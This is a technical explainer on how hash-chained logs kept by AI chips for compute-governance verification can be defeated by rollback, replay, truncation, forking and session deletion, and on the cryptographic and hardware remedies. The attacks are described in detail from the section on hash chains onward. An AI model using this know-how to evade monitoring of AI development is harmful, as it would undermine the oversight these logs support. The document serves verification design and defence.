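# Rollback, replay and selective-deletion attacks on hash-chained AI accelerator logs

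## Why AI accelerators would keep logs, and how the logs are built

Rollback, replay and selective deletion are ways of misleading an inspector with log entries that are all genuine. In a rollback, the log's owner restores an earlier copy. In a replay, the owner presents an old entry as a new one, and in selective deletion, the owner removes chosen entries. Computer security specialists have dealt with such attacks for decades. The attacks now matter to AI policy because several proposals for enforcing rules on AI development would have AI accelerators keep signed logs of their work. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-center processor, such as a GPU or a TPU, that companies use to train and run AI models.

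Regulators today mostly have to take a developer's word for how much computing went into a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU AI Act, a US executive order since revoked and the UK's voluntary scheme, and found that all three rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Regulators also can't learn much by watching a data center from outside. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the starting point for later work on chip logs, pointed out that a beneficial training run and a harmful one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

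Interest in better records has grown as proposals to slow AI development have become more concrete. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each AI company to keep a database of the user, chip type, time window and GPU-hours of every workload, and to publish a summary that a third-party auditor verifies. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing proposal short of switching off the GPUs depends on such disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. But the company's own systems would write these records, and Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their proposal too weak to verify a slowdown, during which companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A log that the chip writes and signs would be harder for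 the company to edit.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into checking that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Missing log entries undermine the second check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one approach to that check, called compute accounting. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the verifier check it, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. That argument fails if entries can disappear without the verifier noticing.

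### The prover and the verifier

The prover owns the chips and must show that it followed the rules. The verifier checks the prover's claims, and an inspector acts on the verifier's behalf. Shavit considered two settings, a government overseeing companies on its own territory and states overseeing each other under an agreement. The international setting is much harder. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya assumes that the prover may be a government that colludes with all of its domestic companies and can call on some of the best hackers in the world.

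Both Shavit and Cankaya model the prover as a covert adversary, a concept from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for a party that cheats only if it expects to go on looking compliant. In Cankaya's summary, cheating stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss it would cause the cheater, exceeds the expected gain. A verifier can therefore tolerate imperfect checks, because a single discovery is enough to end the prover's appearance of compliance. If each violation carries an independent 5% risk of discovery, a prover that commits twenty violations has a 64% chance of being discovered at least once.

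The assumption has limits. Cankaya concedes that a prover can secretly rehearse its attacks on a replica of the monitoring system and use only those that proved reliable, which would lower the 5%. The model also doesn't cover a state that has decided to break an agreement openly. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, so a prover that wants to cheat covertly can't just withhold the log and needs one that looks complete.

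### From a single hash to a signed log

A hash function turns data of any size, from one sentence to a terabyte of model weights, into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, a tiny change to the input gives a quite different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. So a prover can give a verifier the hash today and the data months later, and the verifier can confirm that the data haven't changed. Until then, the hash reveals practically nothing about data as large and unpredictable as a set of model weights, so companies with trade secrets might agree to the arrangement.

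A digital signature shows which device produced a record. The device signs the record with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this device signed exactly this data.

The code that does the hashing and signing would be firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip's basic operation. Chips with secure boot run only firmware signed by the manufacturer. If the manufacturer signs only versions that keep the log, the owner cannot simply install one that does not. Shavit notes that NVIDIA used a similar mechanism to enforce limits on cryptocurrency mining with its GPUs. The verifier also needs to know that the right firmware is running, so the device can provide an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and firmware. NVIDIA's H100 already has secure boot, attestation and a root key fused into the chip at manufacture, according to Ansari, though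 NVIDIA designed them for cloud customers, not for arms control.

A pile of separately signed records has no fixed order and no fixed length. A hash chain supplies the order by including in each entry the hash of the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, tᵢ, mᵢ)

H is the hash function, i the number of the entry, tᵢ its time and mᵢ its content. The chain begins from an agreed value h₀. Each hash hᵢ is computed using hᵢ₋₁, so it depends on every entry up to that point. The device then signs the pair (hₙ, n), which is the latest hash and the number of entries so far. This signed head is roughly a hundred bytes long and commits the device to all n entries.

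For example, one chip might make an entry every hour from 09:00 to 14:00. The content of each entry is a hash, w₁ to w₆, of the model weights in the chip's memory at that moment.

| Entry (i) | Time (tᵢ) | Content (mᵢ) | Chained hash (hᵢ) | What the chip was really doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | w₁ | H(h₀, 1, 09:00, w₁) | Run A, declared |
| 2 | 10:00 | w₂ | H(h₁, 2, 10:00, w₂) | Run A, declared |
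| 3 | 11:00 | w₃ | H(h₂, 3, 11:00, w₃) | Run A, declared |
| 4 | 12:00 | w₄ | H(h₃, 4, 12:00, w₄) | Run B, undeclared |
| 5 | 13:00 | w₅ | H(h₄, 5, 13:00, w₅) | Run B, undeclared |
| 6 | 14:00 | w₆ | H(h₅, 6, 14:00, w₆) | Run A, declared |

The last column is not in the log. An inspector who receives the six entries and the signed head (h₆, 6) sees six hashes that mean nothing on their own, and asks the prover to account for each. The prover can produce the records of run A for w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₆. It has to reveal run B to account for w₄ and w₅, or fail to answer, so it would much rather that entries 4 and 5 did not exist. If it replaced w₄ with an innocent value, h₄, h₅ and h₆ would all change and the signature on the head would no longer match.

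### Shavit's weight snapshots

Shavit proposed logging a hash of the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. Training makes thousands or millions of small updates to them. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds one part of the weights, called a shard, and updates it at every step. The training data, settings and random seed almost completely determine the shard at any moment, so it serves as a fingerprint of the run. Shavit thinks it plausible, though unproven, that a prover would find it very hard to invent a different training history that leads to the same shard.

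At every clock cycle, the chip's firmware has a small probability of interrupting the chip and briefly freezing it. The timing has to be random, because a prover that knew the schedule could swap in a fake set of weights just before each snapshot. The chip sends a copy of its shard to the ordinary processor that hosts it, which saves the copy in storage that the prover controls. The firmware hashes the same memory region and keeps the hash outside the prover's control. Later the verifier asks for the data that produced a hash, and only the original shard will match. The prover must also supply a training transcript in a form that protects its secrets. The transcript consists of the data, settings and intermediate weights that explain how the shard was produced.

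Shavit gives two options for storing the hash. The firmware can store it on the chip, in permanent memory that only the firmware can write. This takes very little room and suits a secure data center with no outside connection, but the only copy of the log stays in the prover's possession until an inspector arrives. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash, send it to a central server that the verifier trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. This puts a copy beyond the prover's reach within moments, but it needs a working connection to a party that both sides can accept. Shavit describes each hash as a separate record. Chaining them is the natural addition from secure logging and adds almost no overhead.

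Real entries would be much rarer than in the hourly example. Freezing one chip can hold up every other chip in the same training run, so Shavit wants as few snapshots as possible and assumes an average of one per chip every ten days in his worked figures. If snapshots arrive at random at that rate, a chip in constant use for 30 days has a chance of 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%, of logging at least one. With 32-byte hashes, a year of entries would take up little more than a kilobyte. But 30 days of work leaves only three entries on average, so a prover that could remove three entries might erase a chip's whole record of a month. This is less alarming for a large run, because it leaves traces on many chips and inspectors would sample among them.

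Before deletion becomes an issue, the logging firmware has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different regions of memory. AI chips also do climate modeling and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such jobs from neural network training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to run without the logging firmware, and the logs would provide assurance only about the rest.

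### Later designs: guarantee processors and network taps

Shavit's design relies on the AI chip to log its own activity. Two later designs move logging to separate hardware, and they differ in what they record and who holds the records.

The first is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. In *Part II* of a three-part study, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe an auditable "guarantee processor" that monitors an accelerator from inside a secure enclosure. For checking past conduct, the enclosure only needs to be tamper-evident, so that interference with a large number of devices would be noticed. Promises about future use require hardware that permanently disables the accelerator when someone attacks it, because a party that no longer cares about being caught could otherwise break the monitor openly and keep using the accelerator.

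In the simplest of their logging options, which follows Shavit, secure hardware stores the hashes of random memory snapshots and the developer keeps the full snapshots. The device could also log network traffic patterns and the kernels (small programs) it runs. The log might stay on site, like an aircraft's black box, until an incident gives someone a reason to open it, or regulators might receive it after a delay long enough for commercial secrets to become outdated. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), envisages verifiable "receipts" that describe which data a device processed and how, so that a verifier could trace how a finished model was produced.

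Logging in that much detail produces a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs perhaps 10 kernels a second and that describing each takes about a kilobyte. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators working on one job would produce a gigabyte of log every second, and a million would produce it faster than a solid-state drive can write. No single device could hold the whole record, so each would have to keep its part, or a summary, and the verifier would have to check that no part was missing.

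Cankaya's working paper proposes collecting evidence from network taps instead of the AI chip. Its premise is that rival states will not be able to trust the same complex chip, because there is no accepted method of proving that an electronic system contains no hidden vulnerability. The taps are simple devices on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. A tap hashes the traffic in both directions, including requests and model outputs, without interpreting it. A passive splitter on the tap's outgoing optical fiber sends the same stream of hashes to the prover and the verifier, and both store it. The prover also keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it, along with a manifest of what each stretch of hashes represents. At any later date, the verifier can pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them, which are checked in an isolated facility inside the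 prover's data center. If the data are missing or do not match the hashes, the prover fails the challenge.

Unlike with a log on the chip, a prover gains little by rewriting its own copy, because the verifier has another. Timekeeping also differs, because the tap sends no timestamps and each party records for itself when a hash arrives. Timestamps are left out because their last digits could be used to smuggle out information. The prover might still drop hashes between the tap and the verifier. Cankaya raises the possibility that the taps could sign a running summary of everything sent so far, using a tree-shaped relative of the hash chain, but leaves the point open. In a related paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a gateway device for the tapped cables and expect a demonstration version to cost about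 as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### How far along the technology is

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance as currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, or speculative. A mechanism "requires R&D" if it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Proof-of-training, the category that includes Shavit's logs, received that rating, as did FlexHEG-based claims, on-chip counting of operations, and the use of trusted execution environments (TEEs) to attest AI workloads. A TEE is a protected area of a processor meant to keep its contents safe from the machine's owner. Remote attestation is rated near-term when it builds on hardware already on sale, and requires R&D when it has to withstand a state with physical access to the chip. Physical inspection is the only verification mechanism rated currently deployable, and it cannot provide continuous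 monitoring. The taxonomy has no separate entry for network taps.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a FlexHEG built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day a manufacturer starts work to the day the new chips have displaced the old ones in frontier AI development. Retrofitting existing machines would be quicker but somewhat less secure.

One promising experimental result from late 2026 relies on measurements taken outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a GPU and trained a detector on permitted work only. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared jobs in the experiment, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Its weak point was the reference recording. If the operator ran training during that recording, the detector could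 later miss hidden training and raise no alarm. Current measurements could be used to check a chip's log, but they do not show whether the log would withstand editing by a determined owner.

Hash-chained accelerator logs are still designs, with no track record under attack. Much of the evidence on how such logs fail comes from older systems, chiefly ordinary server logs and the stored data of TEEs. These systems resemble accelerator logs in the most important respect, which is that someone who controls the machine and its disks may want to change its recorded history. Commercial TEE deployments generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, as Ansari notes, but a verifier has to consider them when a rival keeps the chips in its own buildings.

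## What a valid hash chain proves and what it leaves open

An inspector who accepts a log as the record of a chip's work relies on five properties:

1. Nobody has altered an entry since the device wrote it.
2. The entries are in the order in which the device wrote them.
3. No entry is missing.
4. The log is current, meaning that it runs up to the moment of the inspection.
5. There is only one log, and the device has not signed a different version for someone else.

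A signed hash chain guarantees that the entries are unaltered and in order. It reveals entries missing from the middle of the chain but not from the end. It does not establish that the log is current or that it is the only one. Crosby and Wallach explain in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a log's owner signs a new commitment every time the log grows, and that each commitment fixes a separate history. An auditor therefore has to look for tampering within each signed version and also confirm that the versions agree about the past.

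An unaltered entry may still be inaccurate, because the chain protects an entry only after it is written. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether AI agents may use particular tools and records every decision in a hash chain. The chains included 287 decisions on requests that never got an answer, so an auditor could not infer from an entry that the action had taken place. If firmware hashed the wrong region of a chip's memory, the chain would still be valid, but the hashes would be useless.

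### Changing or removing an entry in the middle

To check the six-entry log from the previous section, the inspector starts from h₀, recomputes each hash and confirms that the entries are numbered 1 to 6. The inspector then compares the final hash and entry number with the signed head (h₆, 6) and verifies the signature.

If the prover changes entry 3, the recomputed h₃ differs from the value the device used for h₄, and the link to entry 4 breaks. Removing entry 3 breaks the same link, and the numbering also jumps from 2 to 4. Swapping two entries also breaks links and puts the numbering out of order.

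The hash function is public, so the prover could repair the links by recomputing everything from entry 3 onward, but the signed head would no longer match. Without a signature or some other outside check, the chain gives little protection against a person who controls the storage. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a system for screening genome-editing plans drawn up by AI agents, and acknowledges that someone with administrative control could rewrite the system's audit log from any point and recompute the chain.

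### Removing the most recent entries

Suppose the prover instead removes entries 5 and 6. Removing the most recent entries in this way is called truncation. Entries 1 to 4 don't depend on later entries, so they still form a valid chain. The same is true of every prefix of a valid chain, meaning every run of entries from the start up to some point. If the device signs a new head after each entry, the prover can also keep the signed head (h₄, 4) from 12:00 and present it as a genuine signature for the shorter log.

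Cutting back to entry 4 would leave one trace of the undeclared run B. To hide the run completely, the prover would have to cut back to entry 3, which would also remove the harmless entry 6. An inspector who expected hourly entries would notice that there were none after 11:00. Missing entries are much weaker evidence under Shavit's random snapshots, which are so rare that a chip in constant use has about a 37% (e⁻¹) chance of logging nothing in any given ten days.

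The shortest prefix is an empty log. In what Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* calls total deletion, the attacker erases everything and claims that no log was ever started. Ma and Tsudik propose registering each log with a trusted party when it begins. For AI chips, supply-chain monitoring, which Shavit wants for other reasons too, can partly address the problem, because a verifier that knows which chips the prover owns also knows how many logs to expect.

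A hash chain alone cannot reveal that entries were deleted from the end of a log, because no later hashes depend on them. Descriptions of hash chains often overlook this. *AuditWeave* (2026), which presents a system for recording AI-assisted work, states that any deletion invalidates the hashes of all subsequent events, but that exposes a deletion only if later events remain in the log. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues note that a truncated log looks exactly like one that was always shorter, so their verification tool accepts a final hash and an entry count stored elsewhere to check the log against.

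Shaw showed the problem in a running system. In a control experiment, Shaw crashed a database that acknowledged records before they were safely on disk. Over five runs, the chains lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run, yet every chain still passed verification. Shaw found the losses only because the test client had kept its own list of the answers it received. These losses were accidental and occurred on a single laptop, but a prover that truncated a log on purpose would leave the same kind of chain.

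### Dropping a whole session

Many devices start a new log session each time they boot. Suppose the chip restarted at 11:30 and again at 13:30. Entries 1 to 3 would form one session, the two entries from run B a second, and the 14:00 entry a third. Each session would have its own starting value, numbering and signed head.

The prover can now selectively delete a whole segment, the session that contains run B. The other two sessions still verify because neither includes a hash from the deleted one. This suits the prover better than truncation because the log still reaches 14:00 and the missing hours look like time when the chip was off.

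A similar weakness went unfixed for more than a decade in journald, the logging service installed by default on almost all modern Linux systems. Dörre and Ottenhues describe it in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*. Journald divides time into periods, 15 minutes long by default, and seals the messages in each period with a key that it then destroys. But it wrote no seal for a period without messages. The verification tool therefore had to tolerate gaps, so an intruder could remove sealed periods from the end of the log and resume logging without raising an alarm. Dörre and Ottenhues recommended sealing every period, including empty ones. In 2023 the developers adopted a weaker version, which still allows some truncation if the service had stopped shortly before the break-in.

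An AI chip could start each session's hash chain from the last hash of the previous session. Deleting a session from the middle of the log would then break the link to the next one. But the chip would have to store that last hash while its power was off, which would give the prover something new to attack.

### Restoring the device to an earlier state

A rollback restores the device's memory to an earlier state that was once valid, while truncation changes only what the inspector sees.

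Suppose the prover copies the device's stored state just after entry 4. The state includes the entry count, 4, and the latest hash, h₄. The device then writes entries 5 and 6, and the prover restores the copy. The firmware finds four entries and no sign of later ones, so it continues from h₄. Its next entry is a different entry 5, labelled 5′. The device signs the new head (h₅′, 5) with its real key, so the inspector has no forgery to find. Entry 5′ would carry a later time than the original entry 5, unless the prover could also set back the clock. To remove all of run B, the prover would restore the state from after entry 3.

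*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) defines a rollback attack on a disk as one that makes reads "only reflect a prefix of prior operations". In its example, a program limits password guesses and keeps the count on disk. An attacker who crashes the machine, restores an earlier copy of the disk and restarts gets a fresh set of guesses every time. The restarted program cannot tell the attack from an ordinary crash.

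*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the same problem on an AI chip that runs only with a license from a regulator and records the licenses it has used. Signing the record would prevent simple edits, but an owner who can write to the memory that holds it can reload an older signed record and reuse a license.

The "rollback protection" listed in the H100's documentation means that the chip will not start with outdated firmware. This does not by itself stop anyone from restoring an outdated log.

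### Two histories from one device

A rollback followed by new work produces a fork, two continuations of one log that are each valid on their own. In the example, the device has signed both (h₅, 5) and (h₅′, 5). The two histories share entries 1 to 4 and differ from entry 5 on.

The prover may abandon the old branch, or it may use both. Lavoie (2023) considers in *2P-BFT-Log* an author who sends different messages under the same entry number to different recipients. A prover that answered to both a domestic regulator and a foreign inspectorate could show each a different branch. A prover can also fork a log without rewinding a running device. Brandenburger and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* that a server's owner may run several copies of a protected program at once and feed each a different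 valid state. If only one copy can run, a fork always involves at least one rollback.

Each branch passes inspection alone, but comparing them exposes a conflict. According to transparency.dev's *Verifying Evolution of Logs vs Maps*, a guide to publicly checkable logs, two signed heads are consistent only if their lists are identical or one is a prefix of the other. The heads (h₅, 5) and (h₅′, 5) fail this test, and their signatures prove that the device issued both. A verifier that had kept the original (h₅, 5) would detect the conflict as soon as the new branch appeared, but one that had kept only (h₄, 4) would not, because both branches extend that head.

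### Sending an old head again

Replay requires no change to the device. At 14:00 the inspector asks for the latest head, and the prover sends (h₄, 4), which the device signed at 12:00. The signature still verifies because it identifies the signer and the message but not when the message was sent. If the prover also hands over entries 1 to 4 as the complete log, the attack is both a replay and a truncation.

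Replaying one old entry inside a chain achieves little. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) explains that in logs built as hash trees, copying an entry into a later position changes the hash of the whole log. Replay works with complete messages and complete logs, including logs from other devices. The prover could present an idle chip's log as the record of a busy one, unless the inspector matches each log to a particular chip. Shavit's inspections similarly begin with the chip's serial number, to confirm that the prover has produced the chip the verifier selected.

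### Why stronger cryptography does not help

Suppose an honest prover hands over entries 1 to 4 and the head (h₄, 4) at 12:00. The verifier has to accept them. At 14:00, a dishonest prover leaves out all later entries and hands over exactly the same data. A check that uses only this data must give the same answer both times, so it accepts the truncated log too.

A better hash function or a longer key would not prevent these attacks, because the prover neither finds two inputs with the same hash nor forges a signature. Encryption hides an entry's contents, but a prover can delete the entry without reading it. Storing extra integrity data beside the log does not help either. Chu and colleagues note that an attacker can restore old copies of both together. Forward-secure signatures, which replace the signing key as the log grows, limit what an intruder can do with a stolen key, but a complete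 copy of the device's earlier state would include the earlier key.

The verifier needs a fact from outside the log, such as the true number of entries, the current time or a head that the device signed earlier. That fact must come from a source the prover cannot rewind. Keeping the fact inside the device is not enough by itself. Brandenburger and colleagues reject storing a hash of the latest state in a TEE's protected memory because that memory is lost at every restart.

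Petrie suggests two remedies for reused licenses, and both meet this requirement. The chip could record each license in a hardware counter that can only increase, or it could send the regulator a request containing fresh random data and wait for a signed reply. Shavit's option of sending every hash to a trusted server also meets it, as does a verifier's own file of old heads. But these facts have to be kept up to date. A verifier that last recorded a head at entry 4 knows the log must contain at least four entries, but not whether there should be six.

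The table below shows what a verifier can detect with only the log and the device's public key, assuming the device signs a head after every entry.

| Attack on the example log | Hash links and entry numbers | Signature on the head | Outside fact that would reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove entry 3 | Fail | Valid | None needed |
| Change entry 3 and recompute the later hashes | Pass | Invalid | None needed |
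| Truncation: remove entries 5 and 6 | Pass | Valid | The true number of entries |
| Selective deletion: drop the session with run B | Pass in each remaining session | Valid for each remaining session | The number of sessions |
| Rollback: restore the state after entry 4 and write entry 5′ | Pass | Valid | A head or count from after the restored state |
| Fork: show each of two verifiers a different entry 5 | Pass on each branch | Valid on each branch | The head shown to the other verifier |
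| Replay: send (h₄, 4) at 14:00 | Pass | Valid | Proof of when the device signed the head |

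## Deleting entries, and signatures that reveal deletion

A truncated log passes inspection because the prover still has a genuine signature for the shorter version. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have looked for ways to make such leftover signatures useless or unavailable. Most of their work assumes that the machine is trustworthy until an intruder takes it over. The owner of an AI accelerator controls the host computer and its disks from the start, so these methods help a verifier only where they do not depend on that assumption.

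### Keys that the device erases

An ordinary signing key gives weak protection to a log kept on a single machine. An intruder who reads the key can rewrite every entry since the log began and sign the new version. Forward security limits the damage. The machine divides time into periods and uses a different key in each. At the end of a period it computes the next key from the current one and then erases the current one:

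kᵢ₊₁ = F(kᵢ)

F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. An intruder who arrives in period 6 finds k₆ and can compute k₇, k₈ and so on, but not k₅. The intruder can therefore forge entries from period 6 onward, but not earlier ones.

Hartung, in *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, credits Bellare and Yee with popularizing the idea in 1997. They wanted to check the work of a machine that starts out trustworthy and then runs in hostile surroundings. Hartung adds that the machine must overwrite each old key, because removing only the link to its file leaves the key on the disk.

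Schneier and Kelsey built a logging system based on forward security in the late 1990s. As Ma and Tsudik describe it, the logging machine shares its first key with a trusted server. The machine adds each entry to a hash chain and attaches a message authentication code (MAC) to the chained hash. A MAC is a short tag that works like a signature, except that the same secret key makes and checks it. The machine changes its key after every entry. The server can derive all the later keys from the first one to check every tag.

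Suppose the chip in the six-entry example used this system, and an intruder took control of it just after 14:00. The intruder would find k₇, but could not replace w₄ with an innocent value, because entry 4 would need a new tag made with k₄, which no longer exists. The intruder could, however, delete entries 4, 5 and 6 along with their tags. Entries 1 to 3 would keep their original, correct tags, and the server would accept them unless it knew from elsewhere that there should be six entries. Forward security prevents an intruder from making new tags for old periods, but it does not prevent truncation, because truncation requires no new tags.

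Ma and Tsudik considered having the machine write entries at a fixed rate, so that the server could calculate how many there should be. They rejected this for ordinary systems, where events arrive irregularly. Some designs instead add "metronome" entries, which record only the time, at regular intervals. These might suit an accelerator better than a server. The firmware can write a metronome entry without freezing the chip or copying its weights, so it would avoid the main overhead of Shavit's snapshots.

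Ma and Tsudik also found that a hurried inspection could miss altered entries. Suppose the server last received the log after entry 2, and an intruder breaks in just before the machine writes entry 6. The intruder changes entry 4, recomputes the later hashes and tags entry 6 with the genuine key k₆. An inspector who sends the server only the final hash and its tag will find nothing wrong. The tags on entries 4 and 5 no longer match, but nobody finds out until the server checks every tag.

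The value of forward security for an accelerator depends on where the keys are kept. Suppose the chip keeps them in hardware designed to be unreadable by its owner. If the owner still managed to extract a key in the third year, entries from the first two years would be safe from forgery, though not from truncation. But if the host computer ever handles the first key, the owner can compute all the later keys and forge any entry. To prevent this, the chip would have to generate the first key internally or receive it from the verifier in a form the host cannot read.

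### One running value for the whole log

Separate tags make truncation easy, because each one remains valid when the others disappear. Ma and Tsudik's answer, published in 2008, was to keep no separate tags. Their method is called forward-secure sequential aggregate authentication. The machine folds each new tag into a single running value and then discards the tag. In the MAC version, the running value after entry i is

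μᵢ = H(μᵢ₋₁ ‖ mac(kᵢ, Lᵢ))

Here Lᵢ is the entry, mac(kᵢ, Lᵢ) is its tag under that entry's key, H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The first running value, μ₁, is the tag of the first entry. After each step the machine computes kᵢ₊₁ and erases the separate tag, the previous running value and kᵢ.

An intruder who arrives after entry 6 finds six entries, the running value μ₆ and the key k₇. To cut the log back to entry 3, the intruder needs μ₃. Computing it from μ₆ would require reversing the hash function, and computing it from the beginning would require k₁, k₂ and k₃, which the intruder doesn't have. A verifier who holds k₁ derives the keys, recomputes the running value from the entries supplied and compares it with the one on the machine. If only three entries are supplied, the result is μ₃, which does not match μ₆.

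The machine ends the log with a closing entry and then erases its last key, so nobody can add to the log afterwards. A log without a closing entry is either still running or was interrupted.

In the MAC version, anyone who can check the log also has the key to forge it. Ma and Tsudik keep two running values under different keys, one for everyday verifiers and one for a trusted server, so the server can detect a verifier's forgery. Two states that distrust each other may have no server they both trust. A verifier could then invent an incriminating entry, and a prover could claim that a real entry had been invented.

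A version with public-key signatures avoids this problem, because the verifier needs only the public key. In the scheme that Hartung uses to explain it, each signature is an element of a mathematical group, and the aggregate is their product:

σ = σ₁ · σ₂ · σ₃ · σ₄ · σ₅ · σ₆

To remove entries 5 and 6, an intruder would have to divide σ by σ₅ · σ₆, but the machine has discarded both signatures. Hartung cites a proof that recovering part of such a product is as hard as a standard problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Signatures from the period of the break-in are not protected, because an intruder who has the current key can recompute them and divide them out. Changing the key after every entry prevents this, but the scheme must then support a very large number of periods.

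Signatures are also much slower than MACs. On a laptop of the time, Ma and Tsudik needed 30 milliseconds to add an entry with the product scheme and about five and a half minutes to verify 10,000 entries. Two other signature schemes took 6 and 12 milliseconds per entry, but Hartung later broke both by recovering the secret key from a run of consecutive signatures. Hartung also found errors in their published security proofs, and knew of no secure scheme of this kind other than the product scheme.

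### One damaged entry spoils the check

With a single running value, if one entry in a million has changed, through tampering or a disk error, the whole log fails verification and the verifier cannot tell which entries are still good. This is awkward for an agreement between states, because a prover could blame any failure on a faulty disk and the verifier would have no entries it knew to be good to question the prover about. Keeping the separate signatures as well would identify the damaged entry. But anyone could then multiply only some of those signatures together to authenticate a shorter log, unless the scheme had further protection.

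*Practical and Robust Secure Logging from Fault-Tolerant Sequential Aggregate Signatures* (Hartung, Kaidel and colleagues, 2017) proposes a compromise in which the machine keeps several aggregate signatures, each covering a different but overlapping selection of entries. Hartung's dissertation gives a small case with six entries and four signatures, which fits the example log.

| Aggregate signature | Entries covered | Result if entry 4 changes | Result if entries 4 and 5 change |
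|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 6 | Fails | Fails |
| B | 1, 2, 5 | Valid | Fails |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | Fails | Fails |
| D | 3, 5, 6 | Valid | Fails |

If only entry 4 changes, signatures B and D still verify, which shows that the other five entries are intact. If entries 4 and 5 both change, all four signatures fail and the verifier learns only that the log has changed. Larger arrangements tolerate more changed entries. In their tests, Hartung and colleagues used one for 1,000 entries that tolerates five changes and one for 10,000 that tolerates eleven. For a fixed number of tolerated changes, the number of signatures grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries.

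The scheme tolerates altered entries better than missing ones. If the prover removes entry 4 and closes the gap, entries 5 and 6 each move up one place. The verifier counts three errors: two entries in the wrong positions and one missing from the end. The verifier can still tell that something is wrong, but may no longer be able to confirm the entries that the prover didn't alter.

Hartung and colleagues protect the end of the log separately. After each entry, the machine signs the number of entries so far with a forward-secure key and erases its signature on the previous number. At the end of each period, it also writes a marker into the log before changing the key. An intruder who wants to shorten the log to three entries needs a signature on the number 3 from the right period. The machine has erased that signature and, if the period has ended, the key that made it is gone too. Hartung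 shows that the log is secure if both of the scheme's underlying signature schemes are, because any attack that succeeds with probability ε can be turned into one that breaks one of them with probability at least ε/2.

Adding an entry took about 60 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop, which is negligible for a chip that logs one snapshot every ten days. The detailed logs that Petrie and Aarne describe would record about ten kernels a second. Signing each record separately would then take 0.6 seconds of the laptop's time every second, which is a heavy load. The machine would have to group many records into one signed entry, and an attacker could delete records that were still waiting to be signed.

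### An owner who keeps copies

The methods described so far depend on the machine discarding its earlier running values and signatures. Anyone who copied μ₃ at 11:00 can present it at 14:00 with entries 1 to 3, and the verifier's calculation will match. A saved signature on the number 3 would also defeat the length check. An intruder who arrived at 14:00 has no such copies unless they survive in a backup, but an owner who controls the disk can save them after every entry.

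Hartung's formal definition of security uses a game in which an attacker may ask for the log's current signature at chosen moments and later tries to pass off a false log. Cutting the log back to one of those moments does not count as a win, because no scheme of this kind could prevent it. If the attacker received a signature after every entry, this exception would cover every possible truncation. An accelerator's owner is in this position if the accelerator gives its host a new signed head after every entry.

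A chip can prevent this by keeping the running value inside and releasing it only to the verifier. This takes little room, since one hash is 32 bytes however long the log is. Such a chip has little need for aggregate signatures. It could use protected memory that survives a loss of power to store the latest hash of a plain chain and the number of entries, and sign both only when the verifier asks. The owner would then have no signature from 11:00 to reuse. But the chip must be able to recognize a real request, or the owner could pose as the verifier and collect a new signature every hour.

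Hartung suggests another approach, in which the signer proves during the inspection that it holds the current key. If the log ends in period 3, the machine must sign something with the key for period 3, or for period 4 if the log ends exactly at a change of key. A machine that has reached period 7 has already erased both keys. The verifier can choose what the machine signs, so a signature saved from an earlier inspection would not work. An owner who cannot read the chip's keys would therefore have to return the chip itself to period 3.

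### Log sealing in journald

Journald, the Linux logging service, is the most widely installed system with forward-secure logging, although administrators have to switch the feature on. In *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, Dörre and Ottenhues found that journald's documentation defined the protection only by saying that sealing may protect log files "from unnoticed alteration". They concluded that an administrator would reasonably expect the verification tool to raise an alarm if an intruder changed, deleted or truncated messages from a period that ended before the intrusion.

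The seals are MACs, and their keys come from a generator that lets the verifier get the key for any period without computing all the keys in between. Dörre and Ottenhues found no fault with this cryptography. They wrote a formal model of a corrected journald and argued that anyone who could defeat it could also break the underlying MAC.

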